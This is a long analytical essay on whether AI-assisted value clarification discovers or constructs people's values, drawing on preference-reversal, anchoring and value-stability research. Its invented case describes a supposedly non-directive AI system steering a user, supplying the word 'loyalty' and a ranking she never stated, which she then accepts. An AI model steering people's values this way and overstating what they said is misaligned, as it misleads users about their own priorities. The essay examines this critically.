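# Whether AI-Assisted Value Clarification Discovers or Constructs People's Values

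## What does it mean to discover or construct a value?

Value clarification is a structured conversation or exercise meant to help a person state what matters to them and how much. Counsellors and clinicians use it with people who face a hard decision. People now also seek this help from AI systems, chiefly large language models, which are programs that learn to converse from very large amounts of text. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether such a conversation brings out a value the person already held or leads them to construct one on the spot that other questions would have changed. Psychologists have studied this since the late 1960s under the name elicitation, which means any procedure that gets a person to state a value or preference, including the questions, their order and the form of the answer.

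### A job or a parent

In an invented case, Marta, who is 46, has been offered a job in another city that pays €15,000 a year more than her current one. Her mother is 81, lives ten minutes away, and has begun to forget to take her tablets. Marta has until Friday to reply. She describes all this to an AI system and asks it to help her see what matters to her. The system is non-directive, meaning it is instructed to help people reason without recommending an answer.

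The AI first asks Marta which of the two decisions she would regret more in ten years. It could as easily have asked what she was hoping for when she applied. The question about regret makes her think about her mother's last years, and she writes several sentences about them, ending with "I can't just leave her."

The system then replies that loyalty sounds very important to her. Marta had not used that word, and "duty", "love" or "worry" would have fitted her sentence about as well. These words have different implications. A person might fulfil a duty by paying for a good carer, while loyalty seems to require being there in person. Marta accepts "loyalty" and adds that she has worked towards a post like this one for eleven years.

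The system then writes a summary in which loyalty to family comes first for Marta, and professional growth matters too but can wait. Marta never said that growth could wait, and she never ranked the two. She replies that the summary is exactly right and that she had not seen this until now.

Nobody told Marta what to do, but the system steered her at each step. It is hard to see how it could have avoided this, since any helper has to ask its questions in some order and in some words. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) begins with almost the same dilemma, a better-paid job in another city and a partner who prefers to stay. Rahman, Sadek and Desai point out that a language model limited to the role of "thinking partner" still chooses which considerations to raise, how to frame them and how much attention to give each.

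### Values, preferences and choices

Marta asked what matters to her, and the system answered with a summary of her values. Her employer wants a decision by Friday. A preference lies between a value and a decision, and the debate over discovery and construction easily goes wrong if the three are confused.

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Loyalty to her family is one of Marta's values if it guides how she spends her holidays and whom she lends money to, as well as whether she moves for a job. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as staying over moving. A choice is a single act, and it can conflict with a person's values and preferences. Marta might prefer to stay but sign the contract anyway because she is tired and the recruiter is on the phone.

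One cannot infer a person's value from their preference. Marta might prefer to stay because she is loyal, because she is attached to a safe routine, or because her relatives would disapprove of a move. Her values do not determine her preference either, since the same loyalty could be a reason to take the better-paid job and hire help. The different uses of the word "value" obscure this distinction. Gregory, in *Choices and Preferences*, observes that economists typically use "value" for something one can express in dollars, while most other people mean that a thing matters to them, their family or their community. Much of the research on "constructed values" concerns prices and rankings of options, so applying its findings to loyalty or achievement requires further argument.

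One can also be a constructivist about preferences and a realist about values. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that because nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, people must construct specific preferences from more basic values. On that view, Marta had no ranking of the two jobs before the offer arrived and had to work one out from her more basic values. The harder question is whether those values were themselves definite, and in particular whether she already had a ranking of loyalty and achievement.

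### Schwartz's circle and the portrait questionnaire

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew one of the most prominent maps of such values. He derives ten basic values from people's biological needs, the needs of coordinated social life, and the survival needs of groups. He arranges them in a circle that runs from self-direction through stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a slice), benevolence, and universalism, then back to self-direction.

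A value's position on the circle represents its motivation. A single action can often serve two neighbouring values, as when a promotion brings both success and authority over others. Values on opposite sides compete, because an action that serves one tends to obstruct the other. Schwartz gives an example close to Marta's trouble. Seeking personal success is likely to get in the way of helping others who need help, so achievement competes with benevolence, his term for care for the people one is often in contact with. Schwartz (2022) notes that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts at different times.

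Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. The nations share the pattern of conflicts and compatibilities, but individuals differ a great deal in how much weight they give each value. So the circle can explain why Marta's decision is painful, but not which value matters more to her. Schwartz's account also suggests why she is asking now. He holds that values seldom influence everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware of them when a possible action has conflicting implications for values they cherish. Marta may have acted on benevolence for decades without having to compare it with achievement.

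Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to find out how a person ranks the values. Respondents read short descriptions of other people and rate, on a six-point scale, how similar each one is to themselves. A study of attitudes to old buildings, *Beyond stone and timber*, prints sample items from the 21-item version. The achievement portrait begins "Being very successful is important to them", and the benevolence portrait describes someone who finds it very important to help the people around them.

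Raw ratings mislead because some people rate everything high. The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts the person's average rating over all items from their score for each value. The German social-science institute GESIS recommends it for this scale. Suppose Marta gives the two benevolence portraits a 6 and a 5, gives the two achievement portraits a 5 and a 4, and averages 4.2 over the whole questionnaire. Her raw scores are 5.5 for benevolence and 4.5 for achievement, and her centred scores are +1.3 and +0.3. Achievement matters to her slightly more than the average value does, and benevolence clearly more. Another respondent with the same 4.5 for achievement but an overall average of 5.0 gets a centred score of −0.5. Centred scores are value priorities, the relative weight a person gives to different values at a given moment.

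The standard questionnaire deliberately leaves out context, but Schwartz (2021) acknowledges in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that people's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones. Marta may weigh things differently at her desk on Thursday night than she does on average. The questionnaire is also imprecise. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items for one value agree, averages only .57 for the 21-item version, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is unsurprising with two or three items per value, but it means a small difference between two readings of the same person may be noise.

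Questionnaires of this kind assume discovery rather than construction, because they treat people's values as existing before they answer. Schwartz's older survey lists abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth" for people to rate, and he acknowledges that this assumes they have consciously articulated their values and have direct access to them. The portraits require only that people can recognise their values when they compare themselves with others, even if they have no abstract conception of them.

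### Three umpires and a fourth position

In *Anomalies* (1990), the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old baseball joke to describe the alternatives. An umpire decides whether each pitch is a strike, meaning roughly that it passed through the zone where the batter could fairly hit it. In the joke, one umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

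Tversky and Thaler illustrate three views of values with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, fallible discovery, values exist the way body temperature does, and people perceive and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Both are discovery views, on which the procedure reports, well or badly, a value that already existed. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them. This is the construction view, on which the stated value is put together during the procedure and depends on it. Tversky and Thaler judged that this view best fitted the research they reviewed, on people who rank two options one way when choosing and the opposite way when pricing.

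For a long time, most researchers assumed that values are discovered rather than constructed. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, calls it "an article of faith" in the field that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questions are neutral tools for bringing them out.

The review article *Values and preferences* (2011) separates two meanings of "constructed". A preference may be constructed in the sense that it changes with the context, or in the sense that the person calculates it at the time of choice. A preference can be constructed in one sense but not the other. Most people would have to work out 17 times 24, but the answer is 408 whoever asks. Marta might likewise work out an order between loyalty and achievement for the first time on Thursday night and reach the same order under any sensible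 questioning. A defender of discovery could accept this, because Marta would have discovered what her commitments imply. The full construction view requires both that she put the answer together during the conversation and that its content depend partly on the conversation.

Suppose a fourth umpire works with a strike zone whose edges are vague, and his calls over a season settle where they lie. He would be wrong to call a ball in the dirt a strike, but near the edge his calls help make it true that a pitch was a strike. The articulation view, which the philosopher Charles Taylor did most to develop, treats putting a value into words in a similar way. The words must fit something already there, but they also help fix what it is. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, takes a related line, treating values as policies of attention that result from "constitutive judgements",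 a phrase that ordinarily means judgements that help make the thing they are about. On the articulation view, Marta arrived with a strong but unsorted attachment to her mother. The word "loyalty" had to fit that attachment, and accepting the word made the attachment more definitely loyalty than before.

### What each position predicts

| Position | Do equivalent ways of asking agree? | Does the answer last? | Does the person recognise it as theirs? | Would a different conversation have ended elsewhere? |
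|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible discovery | Roughly; better questions narrow the gaps | Yes, for as long as the value itself does | Usually, though a wrong report may also feel right | Only through error |
| Direct knowledge | Yes | Yes | At once, and without surprise | No |
| Construction | Only where the procedures push the same way | Not reliably, unless the person goes on to act on it | Often, because the materials are theirs | Yes, and neither ending need be mistaken |
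| Articulation | Within limits | Often, because stating the value helps to settle it | Yes, and they reject words that do not fit | Yes, within limits; some endings would be wrong |

The easiest of these to test is whether equivalent ways of asking agree. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to weighing. Two objects come out in the same order whether one puts them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighs each alone on a sliding scale. The matching requirement for preferences, called procedure invariance, is that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ranking. Marta could choose between staying and going, or she could name the pay rise that would make the new job exactly as attractive as staying. If she chooses to stay when the offer is €15,000 more, the figure she names should be above €15,000. If she names €10,000, the two procedures have ranked her options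 in opposite orders.

A result like that counts against direct knowledge but does not refute fallible discovery, because a poor thermometer also gives inconsistent readings of a real temperature. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson has defended inherent preferences in roughly this way. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply to him, he argues that many demonstrations of construction could come from the experimenters' methods combined with people's difficulty in judging absolute values. This defence is reasonable up to a point, but if every disagreement between answers is treated as measurement error, no result could count against the view. Its defender therefore also needs to predict that answers from different starting points will converge as the questions improve and people get more time.

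How long an answer lasts is less informative than it seems about whether the conversation discovered or constructed it. Schwartz describes how people typically give more importance to values they can readily attain and less to those their circumstances block. (Power and security are exceptions, and grow in importance when people lack them.) If Marta stays, she can do well at caring for her mother but not at the career she passed up. Five years later she may sincerely rank benevolence far above achievement, whatever her order was on the night of the conversation. The summary would then have lasted because she acted on it. An answer that fades within days is also ambiguous. There may never have been a value behind it, or the conversation may have shifted her priorities for one evening while her general ranking stayed the same.

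The positions differ most over the conversation Marta did not have. She cannot run it herself, but an experimenter can come close by randomly assigning many people to different conversations about the same dilemma and comparing where they end up. Even a difference between the groups would not settle whether values are discovered or constructed, because the fallible discovery view also allows different endings, though it holds that at least one of them is an error. On the construction view, there is no earlier fact for either ending to have got wrong, but some endings can still be better than others. Slovic cites a proposal he made with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that people who design surveys of environmental values should work as architects rather than archaeologists, and build an expression of value that one can defend.

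### Why "it felt like a discovery" does not decide it

Marta said that the summary was exactly it and that she had not seen it until now. Her remark counts slightly against the view that people know their values directly, since people aren't surprised by what they already know. It barely helps decide among the other positions, although people tend to treat such remarks as strong evidence for discovery.

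If the system had first asked Marta what she would be proud of at sixty, she might have written about the eleven years. The system might then have offered the word "independence" and ended with a summary that put building a working life of her own first and said she wanted to look after her mother in a way that lets her keep it. She might well have replied that this was exactly it. This summary, too, would have drawn on her own sentences and ranked concerns that had been in conflict, with Friday approaching. Her relief would be real in either case, but she could not tell from the inside whether she was relieved to have an answer or was recognizing one she already had. She also has only one conversation to go by, so she cannot compare the two summaries.

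There is a little evidence that people's impressions are a poor guide here. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the AI system did not predict whose value priorities had shifted. Those ratings covered things like reply quality and trust in the system, so the finding does not directly concern the feeling of having discovered something.

The feeling does show endorsement, meaning that the person, on reflection, accepts a value or the process that led to it. Endorsement may well matter for what Marta should do next, but it doesn't establish where the value came from.

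Marta's refusals would be better evidence of what she already valued than her agreement. If the system had offered "duty" and she had answered that it was nothing like a duty, then something in her was already definite enough to rule out that word, which is hard to explain on a pure construction view. We should expect such refusals if either fallible discovery or articulation is correct. In the actual conversation, the system proposed only one word and one ranking, so she had no alternatives to reject.

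## Why do psychologists say that preferences are constructed?

Psychologists began to describe preferences as constructed because of experiments on gambling. Bets have little in common with values such as loyalty to a parent, but they work well for testing procedure invariance. An experimenter can ask about the same bet in two ways. The person has all the facts both times, so new information cannot explain a difference between the answers.

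### One pair of bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, put this pair to students:

- The P bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. It is $3.95 for the P bet (0.99 × $4 minus 0.01 × $1) and $3.94 for the $ bet (0.33 × $16 minus 0.67 × $2). A person could reasonably prefer either one, since the P bet almost always pays and the $ bet can pay four times as much. Procedure invariance requires only that they prefer the same bet however the experimenter asks.

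The 173 students in the first experiment chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. On the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic report in detail, the students chose the P bet about half the time but put the higher price on the $ bet 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. Hardly anyone chose the $ bet and then asked more for the P bet. The students also rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The ratings averaged 2.94, so the students were not indifferent between the bets, and they felt as strongly about choices they later contradicted as about the rest.

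Suppose a student chooses the P bet over the $ bet, then asks $3.80 for the P bet and $7 for the $ bet. If he means these prices, the P bet is worth exactly $3.80 to him and the $ bet exactly $7. Since he prefers $7 to $3.80, he should prefer the $ bet, but he chose the P bet. A dealer could sell him the $ bet for $7, let him swap it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for $3.80. The student would lose $3.20 without playing either bet, and the dealer could then repeat the trades.

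In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this trap, which economists call a money pump, to students who had played the bets for real money. Of the eleven students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. One student said his choices and prices were "two different models".

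### Could it be carelessness?

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether people with fixed preferences could have produced these results by making mistakes. They assumed that each person truly prefers one bet in a pair but sometimes reports the wrong one, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If *p* is the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, the results allow one to calculate *p* × (1 − *p*). That product is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. In the three experiments it came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, which no value of *p* can produce.

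The values are close enough to 0.25 that one might still try *p* = ½, but random errors should then produce both kinds of reversal equally often. In the first experiment, people chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet in 42.5% of responses, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Random error cannot explain this imbalance. A systematic bias still could, just as a thermometer might always read two degrees high, and most later arguments for pre-existing preferences depend on some version of this idea.

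To test whether the effect also held outside the laboratory, Lichtenstein and Slovic set up a game on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and a computer screen. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a version of their 1973 paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) report that 44 players completed 53 games with their own money. Most played for 5 or 10 cents a chip, but games lasted one to four hours, and the largest loss was $82.75. Among the favourable pairs, players chose the P bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the $ bet higher.

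Half the pairs in the casino were bets that lose money on average. For these pairs, players stated how much they would pay the dealer to be rid of each bet, and the reversal went in the opposite direction. When players had chosen the $ bet over the P bet, they later offered more to escape the $ bet 76% of the time. A habit of asking high prices or a wish to keep one's bets cannot explain this result, because either would have worked against it. The evidence from the losing bets is somewhat weaker, since the researchers had to set aside 182 of 530 responses because the player had priced one bet of the pair as attractive and the other as unattractive.

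### Why prices and choices disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversal to how people price bets. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but adjusts too little. The P bet needs hardly any adjustment, because a 99% chance of $4 is worth nearly $4, but the $ bet needs a large one, because a 33% chance of $16 is worth far less than $16. In the first experiment, the students priced P bets an average of 7 cents below expected value and $ bets an average of $3.56 above it. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they can compare the odds directly.

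Slovic says that he, Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later looked for the source of the inconsistency. They picked a sum of money between a person's two prices and asked the person to choose between that sum and each bet. For the student who asked $3.80 and $7, the sum could be $5. He has already chosen the P bet over the $ bet, so his two new choices point to one of four diagnoses.

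| $5 or the $ bet? | $5 or the P bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The $ bet | $5 | His choices themselves go round in a circle |
| $5 | $5 | He overpriced the $ bet |
| The $ bet | The P bet | He underpriced the P bet |
| $5 | The P bet | He did both |

Only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices. In the other 90%, people's choices were consistent with one another but not with their prices, which is a failure of procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the $ bet alone. Slovic warns that "overpricing" only describes a gap between a price and a choice, and does not mean that the choice shows what the person truly prefers.

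The researchers came to attribute the anchoring on winnings to compatibility, meaning that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and winnings are both in dollars. If this explanation is right, reversals should be rarer when the prize is a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and with such prizes they fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility can also explain reversals that don't involve gambling. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

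Compatibility does not explain why about a quarter of people still reverse their preferences when the prizes are not money. A different mechanism may account for some of these reversals. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic gave people two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who filled in $40 million as the cost of the life-saving programme thought it was only as good as its rival at that cost, so they should choose the rival when the programme costs $55 million, as it did in the complete version. Judging by the figures people filled in, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

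This is the prominence effect. The more important attribute weighs more when people choose between options than when they match them, which means adjusting one option until it equals the other. A person who has to choose can ask which option is better on the most important attribute, which gives them a reason they can defend to themselves and others. Matching forces them to decide how much of one attribute is worth how much of another. Slovic mentions a similar result with cleaner air and a better computer. People tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them showed this reversal.

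Marta's decision is more like the road-safety problem than a bet. If she chooses between staying and going, she might ask whether her mother or her career matters more, and decide to stay. If she has to name the pay rise that would make going and staying equally attractive, she has to think in euros, and she could well name a figure below the €15,000 on offer, which would imply that she prefers to go. The prominence effect, if it extends to decisions like hers, predicts an inconsistency in this direction.

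### The economists' attempts to remove the effect

Economic theory assumes that a person has an order of preference over all the options and picks the highest one available. David Grether and Charles Plott saw that preference reversals threatened this assumption, and in 1979 they published experiments designed, in their words, "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen ways the effect might be an artefact. The reversals remained even when they paid people more, let them say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for bargaining habits, and had economists run the sessions in case people behaved oddly around psychologists.

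Other economists raised the stakes and put the cash on the desk in front of the participant, which made the effect somewhat less common in one case but did not remove it. Letting people trade bets in an experimental market did not remove it either. In the 1990s, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, and then James Cox and Grether, removed it by using markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistent answers.

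The market may have succeeded by helping people find out what they had preferred all along, or by training them to give consistent answers. We cannot tell which from the consistency alone, but later experiments give a reason to suspect training.

### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, wine and Belgian chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay, under rules that might oblige them to buy. Although the digits had nothing to do with the products, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For every product, students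 with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the others.

A number that influences a later judgement in this way is an anchor. The students may have known too little about keyboards and taken any hint they could get, so the researchers next tested something people could experience in full before pricing it, a loud and unpleasant tone played through headphones. They divided 132 people into three groups. They asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen to the tone again for 10 cents, asked another the same question about 50 cents, and did not ask the third about a price. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing tones of different lengths. The 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group wanted about 40. This gap did not narrow over nine rounds, even though the payments were real and people heard the tone again whenever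 the price they named was low enough.

Within each group, people wanted more money for longer tones, in stable proportions. An economist who saw only one group would conclude that its members knew exactly what a minute of noise was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that something irrelevant sets the general level of people's answers, and people then keep later answers in line with the first.

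Another experiment shows how strongly people's first answer can influence their later ones. One group priced tones lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds, in that order, while another group priced them in reverse. Their first prices were fairly close, at $3.78 for the shortest tone in the first group and $5.16 for the longest in the second. Each group then adjusted from its own starting point. For the same 300-second tone, the first group asked for $5.56 and the second for $3.65. By the last round, the first group wanted $7.15 for the longest tone and the second wanted $2.01 for the shortest.

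The researchers also ran a market test, in which groups of six to eight people bid against one another for the chance to earn money by listening to a tone. Before bidding, people answered a hypothetical question that mentioned either 10 cents or a dollar. Repetition and competition made bids within each group more alike, but the groups settled on different prices. The average payment for a tone was 59 cents after the one-dollar question and 8 cents after the 10-cent question, so agreement within a group didn't show that it had found a true price.

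The anchors changed the prices people gave but not how they ranked things. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security number. In the social security version of the noise experiment, people also ranked the tone among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by seconds or finding that the milk had gone off, and the anchor did not affect the ranking. These people could not say what the noise was worth in dollars, but they knew roughly how unpleasant it was. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec), reports cases in which people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after trying a sample of it.

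### Replications and smaller effects

Later researchers found the anchoring of prices less dependable than these experiments suggest. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchoring replicates well when people estimate facts, but that studies of what people will pay have had inconsistent results. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies. The effect was weaker in selling tasks and when the anchor had little to do with the item, and stronger when the anchor was not random.

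*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of anchoring in general, reports a large average effect even after correcting for unpublished null results, but a smaller effect or none for anchors that come from random numbers. It also links financial incentives to smaller effects, whereas Li and colleagues could not detect any influence of incentives.

The keyboard result, in which a random number made a threefold difference, is probably an extreme case. The stronger effect of non-random anchors is harder to interpret, because a person who is told a plausible price has some reason to learn from it. Anchoring still appears in the smaller estimates, though, and Ariely and colleagues' account can accommodate them. They suppose that a person has a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. The person would immediately accept a price of $2 or reject one of $100,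 but within the range nothing they know settles the decision, so an irrelevant cue can influence it. On this account a small anchoring effect means a narrow range, so the size of the effect roughly measures how much the person had already made up their mind.

### When people have answers ready

In his 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who had worked with Slovic and Lichtenstein on labile values, asked when researchers should expect people to have already made up their minds. He describes two extreme assumptions. The first is that people have articulated values, meaning they already hold an answer to nearly any question a researcher might ask, and the researcher's job is to ask clearly. The second is that people have only basic values, plus a few firm opinions about very familiar matters, and must infer everything else. Between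 these extremes, Fischhoff places people with partial perspectives, who have thought about some sides of an issue and would give stable answers to questions about only those sides.

Fischhoff's main point is that whether to assume people have articulated values depends on the topic. People are likely to have them when they know the issue personally, it affects them, and they have heard others discuss it. It helps if the options have few consequences, and if those consequences are similar in kind, certain, and within the person's experience. It also helps if the person faces the issue in a single role, without being torn between roles such as daughter and employee.

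Marta's decision meets only some of these conditions. She has known her mother all her life, and the outcome matters a great deal to her. But the consequences are many, uncertain and unlike one another, she has never had to weigh this job against her mother's care, and she faces the choice in two roles at once. By Fischhoff's criteria, we should expect her to have definite views about her mother's care, and probably about her work, but no existing view of how much of one she would give up for the other.

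If people have only basic values on a topic, a single quick question will produce a neat answer that depends on how the researcher worded it. If they already have a considered view, a long exercise in working out implications may confuse them or lead them to abandon it. Fischhoff's argument therefore supports finding out, for each topic, how much thinking the person has already done, rather than treating every stated value as a construction.

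### The case for preferences that already exist

Several researchers think the construction view claims too much, and one possible objection concerns how people interpret questions. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick point out in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* that people fill in details when a survey question is too bare to answer and ignore details when a real choice is too rich. They may then evaluate a different offer from the one the researcher had in mind, so two answers that seem inconsistent could be consistent answers to different questions. This can't explain the results with bets, where the terms were complete and the instructions detailed, but it is a serious possibility when the question is about loyalty.

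Simonson went further in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), arguing that an inherent preference can lie dormant until a person meets the right object, even a product that nobody has yet invented. A hotel guest choosing between a soft, a medium and a firm pillow may have no idea which one she will like, and a well-designed menu could push her towards any of them. Once she lies down, she finds out whether she likes the pillow, and the menu has little influence on that. In his view, the laboratory demonstrations of constructed preferences mostly concern comparisons between options on a page, and are weak evidence of how much a person will like the thing itself.

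In one of the replies published with the article, James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne answered that researchers on construction had never denied that people bring stable tastes to their choices. That leaves a narrower dispute about whether an inherent preference can explain anything before the person has had the experience that reveals it. The pillow example favours Simonson because the guest gets feedback within a minute and can try all three, while Marta cannot live in each city for five years and compare them.

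Plott had set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversals, but his 1996 theory, the discovered preference hypothesis, accepts them while maintaining that people have underlying preferences. According to the hypothesis, people facing an unfamiliar task at first respond impulsively, understand little of their situation and make systematic mistakes. With practice, feedback and real incentives, their choices settle on what they actually prefer. At a further stage, they also take into account that other people are choosing rationally. The markets that finally eliminated preference reversals provided practice, feedback and real incentives, which fits the hypothesis well.

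Plott's hypothesis also predicts that people who start from different places should end up in the same place, and the fallible discovery view depends on this prediction. The noise auctions count against it, since groups with different anchors settled on different prices. It is fair to object that nine rounds are few, and that an auction for an unpleasant noise teaches people what their neighbours bid but never corrects a price that is wrong for them. But if people need many rounds and corrective feedback to discover their preferences, the hypothesis applies well to goods they buy every week and much less to decisions they make once.

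The best evidence for stability concerns values, not preferences. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed New Zealand adults over three years and found that people largely kept their places relative to one another, so someone who cared more than most about achievement still did later. Michele Vecchione and colleagues (2016) found considerable continuity over eight years in young Italian adults, at an age when much else in life is changing. Correlations between two rounds of a questionnaire may understate this stability. If a short scale has a reliability of .57, the average alpha of the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire, two rounds will correlate at only about .57 even if nobody has changed.

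These findings count against the idea that people make up their values each time someone asks. But they do not show that people never constructed those values, since a person might have settled on one at twenty, partly by chance, and lived by it ever since. The findings also describe how a person ranks relative to other people. Marta could stay in the top tenth for benevolence and the top fifth for achievement for decades and still have no settled answer when the two conflict over a job offer.

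### How preferences settle and how they fade

If people construct preferences for new things and have stable ones for familiar things, some process must make preferences stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tried to observe it, again with unpleasant sounds. Each sound had a loudness, a length and a number of points worth money to the listener. Of 84 students, some only read descriptions of the sounds, some also heard them, some made easy choices in which one sound was clearly the better deal, and some made hard choices with real trade-offs. All the students then made 45 choices and rated the sounds. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often each student's choices contradicted the student's final ratings.

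They concluded that preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced hard trade-offs. The evidence is only suggestive, because the planned comparisons of total contradictions were not significant and the conclusion depends on how the groups changed over the 45 choices. Students who had made easy choices were the most confident in their preferences, and those who had made hard ones were the least confident. The first group apparently mistook the ease of the task for knowledge of their own preferences.

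In another of their experiments, 39 students made twelve choices among sets of three microwave ovens. They became faster, and the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Choosing at random would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so even in the second half the students' preferences were far from fixed. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish this settling of preferences from acquiring a taste, as when a beer drinker moves from sweet beers to bitter ones. The drinker's earlier dislike of bitter beer was real, so he has not discovered that he liked it all along.

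In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) studied what happens to a preference that someone constructs for one decision and then leaves alone. They asked students to imagine choosing between two jobs, a choice close to Marta's but with less at stake. One job offered a higher salary and more holiday, and the other a shorter commute and a private office. The students rated how desirable and how important each feature was before they knew of the offers, again just after choosing, and once more a week later, after learning that both companies had moved out of state.

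By the time students made their decision, their ratings had shifted in favour of the job they chose. Its good points seemed better and its drawbacks milder, while the job they turned down seemed worse on both counts. Earlier work by the same group indicates that most of this shift happens before people announce a decision, so it is more than a justification after the fact. The shift also amplified preferences that students already had. They generally chose the job that their first ratings favoured, but those ratings had favoured it by too small a margin for them to feel comfortable choosing.

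A week later, the desirability ratings had returned to their original levels. In a second experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, they returned within about fifteen minutes for three of the four groups. The researchers see an advantage in this, since a preference that someone inflates to get through one hard choice does not constrain the next. But people can also come to regret their choice, because the chosen job loses its extra appeal after they decide.

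The importance ratings did not recover as clearly. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57, and a week later it had risen only to 4.75. With 28 students this may be noise. But advisors who help people clarify their values ask about something closer to importance than to desirability, so it would be rash to assume that such shifts always fade. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the setting also favoured fading, because the choice was imaginary and the students had no reason to think about it again. The researchers expect preferences to last longer when people keep returning to a decision or when the situation is new to them.

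### When each side is right

The disagreement shrinks when the parts of a preference are considered separately. When options differ on one familiar dimension, people often have a definite view about which are better and how they rank. They prefer the better wine, the shorter noise and the keyboard, and an irrelevant number does not change this. They tend to lack a definite view about how much an option is worth to them, or how much of one thing they would give up for another when they have never had to make that trade. The anchoring experiments and the prominence effect both involve these less definite judgments.

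Discovery also better describes cases where people have chosen often, received quick feedback and borne the consequences of their mistakes, as Plott supposed, or where an experience can settle the matter, as with Simonson's pillow. Even then, a person's consistency isn't enough evidence, since the noise auctions produced consistency without any common value. The strongest check is whether people who began with different questions or anchors end with the same answer. Construction better describes a first choice between unlike goods when the person can't try again or sample the alternative.

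Many of life's larger decisions combine a long-held value with an unfamiliar trade-off. Marta has cared about her mother for decades, and research on stability suggests that the weight she generally gives to this care will change slowly. But how much of it she would give up for this job is a new question. Ariely and colleagues describe people as having a range of acceptable prices for wine, and Marta has something like a range of acceptable answers. Answers outside it are plainly wrong for her, but within it, her answer may depend on how someone asks.

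She can learn something about how wide that range is. If she chooses between the jobs and also names the pay rise that would make them equal, and the two answers agree, she has some reason to think that her answers don't just depend on how the question is asked. If she gives the same answers some days later, the temporary inflation in ratings that Simon and colleagues measured has probably worn off. That second check is difficult for Marta because the ratings in their experiments were most lopsided at the moment of choosing, and she has to reply to her employer on Friday, the morning after the conversation.

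## How far do framing and question order move stated values?

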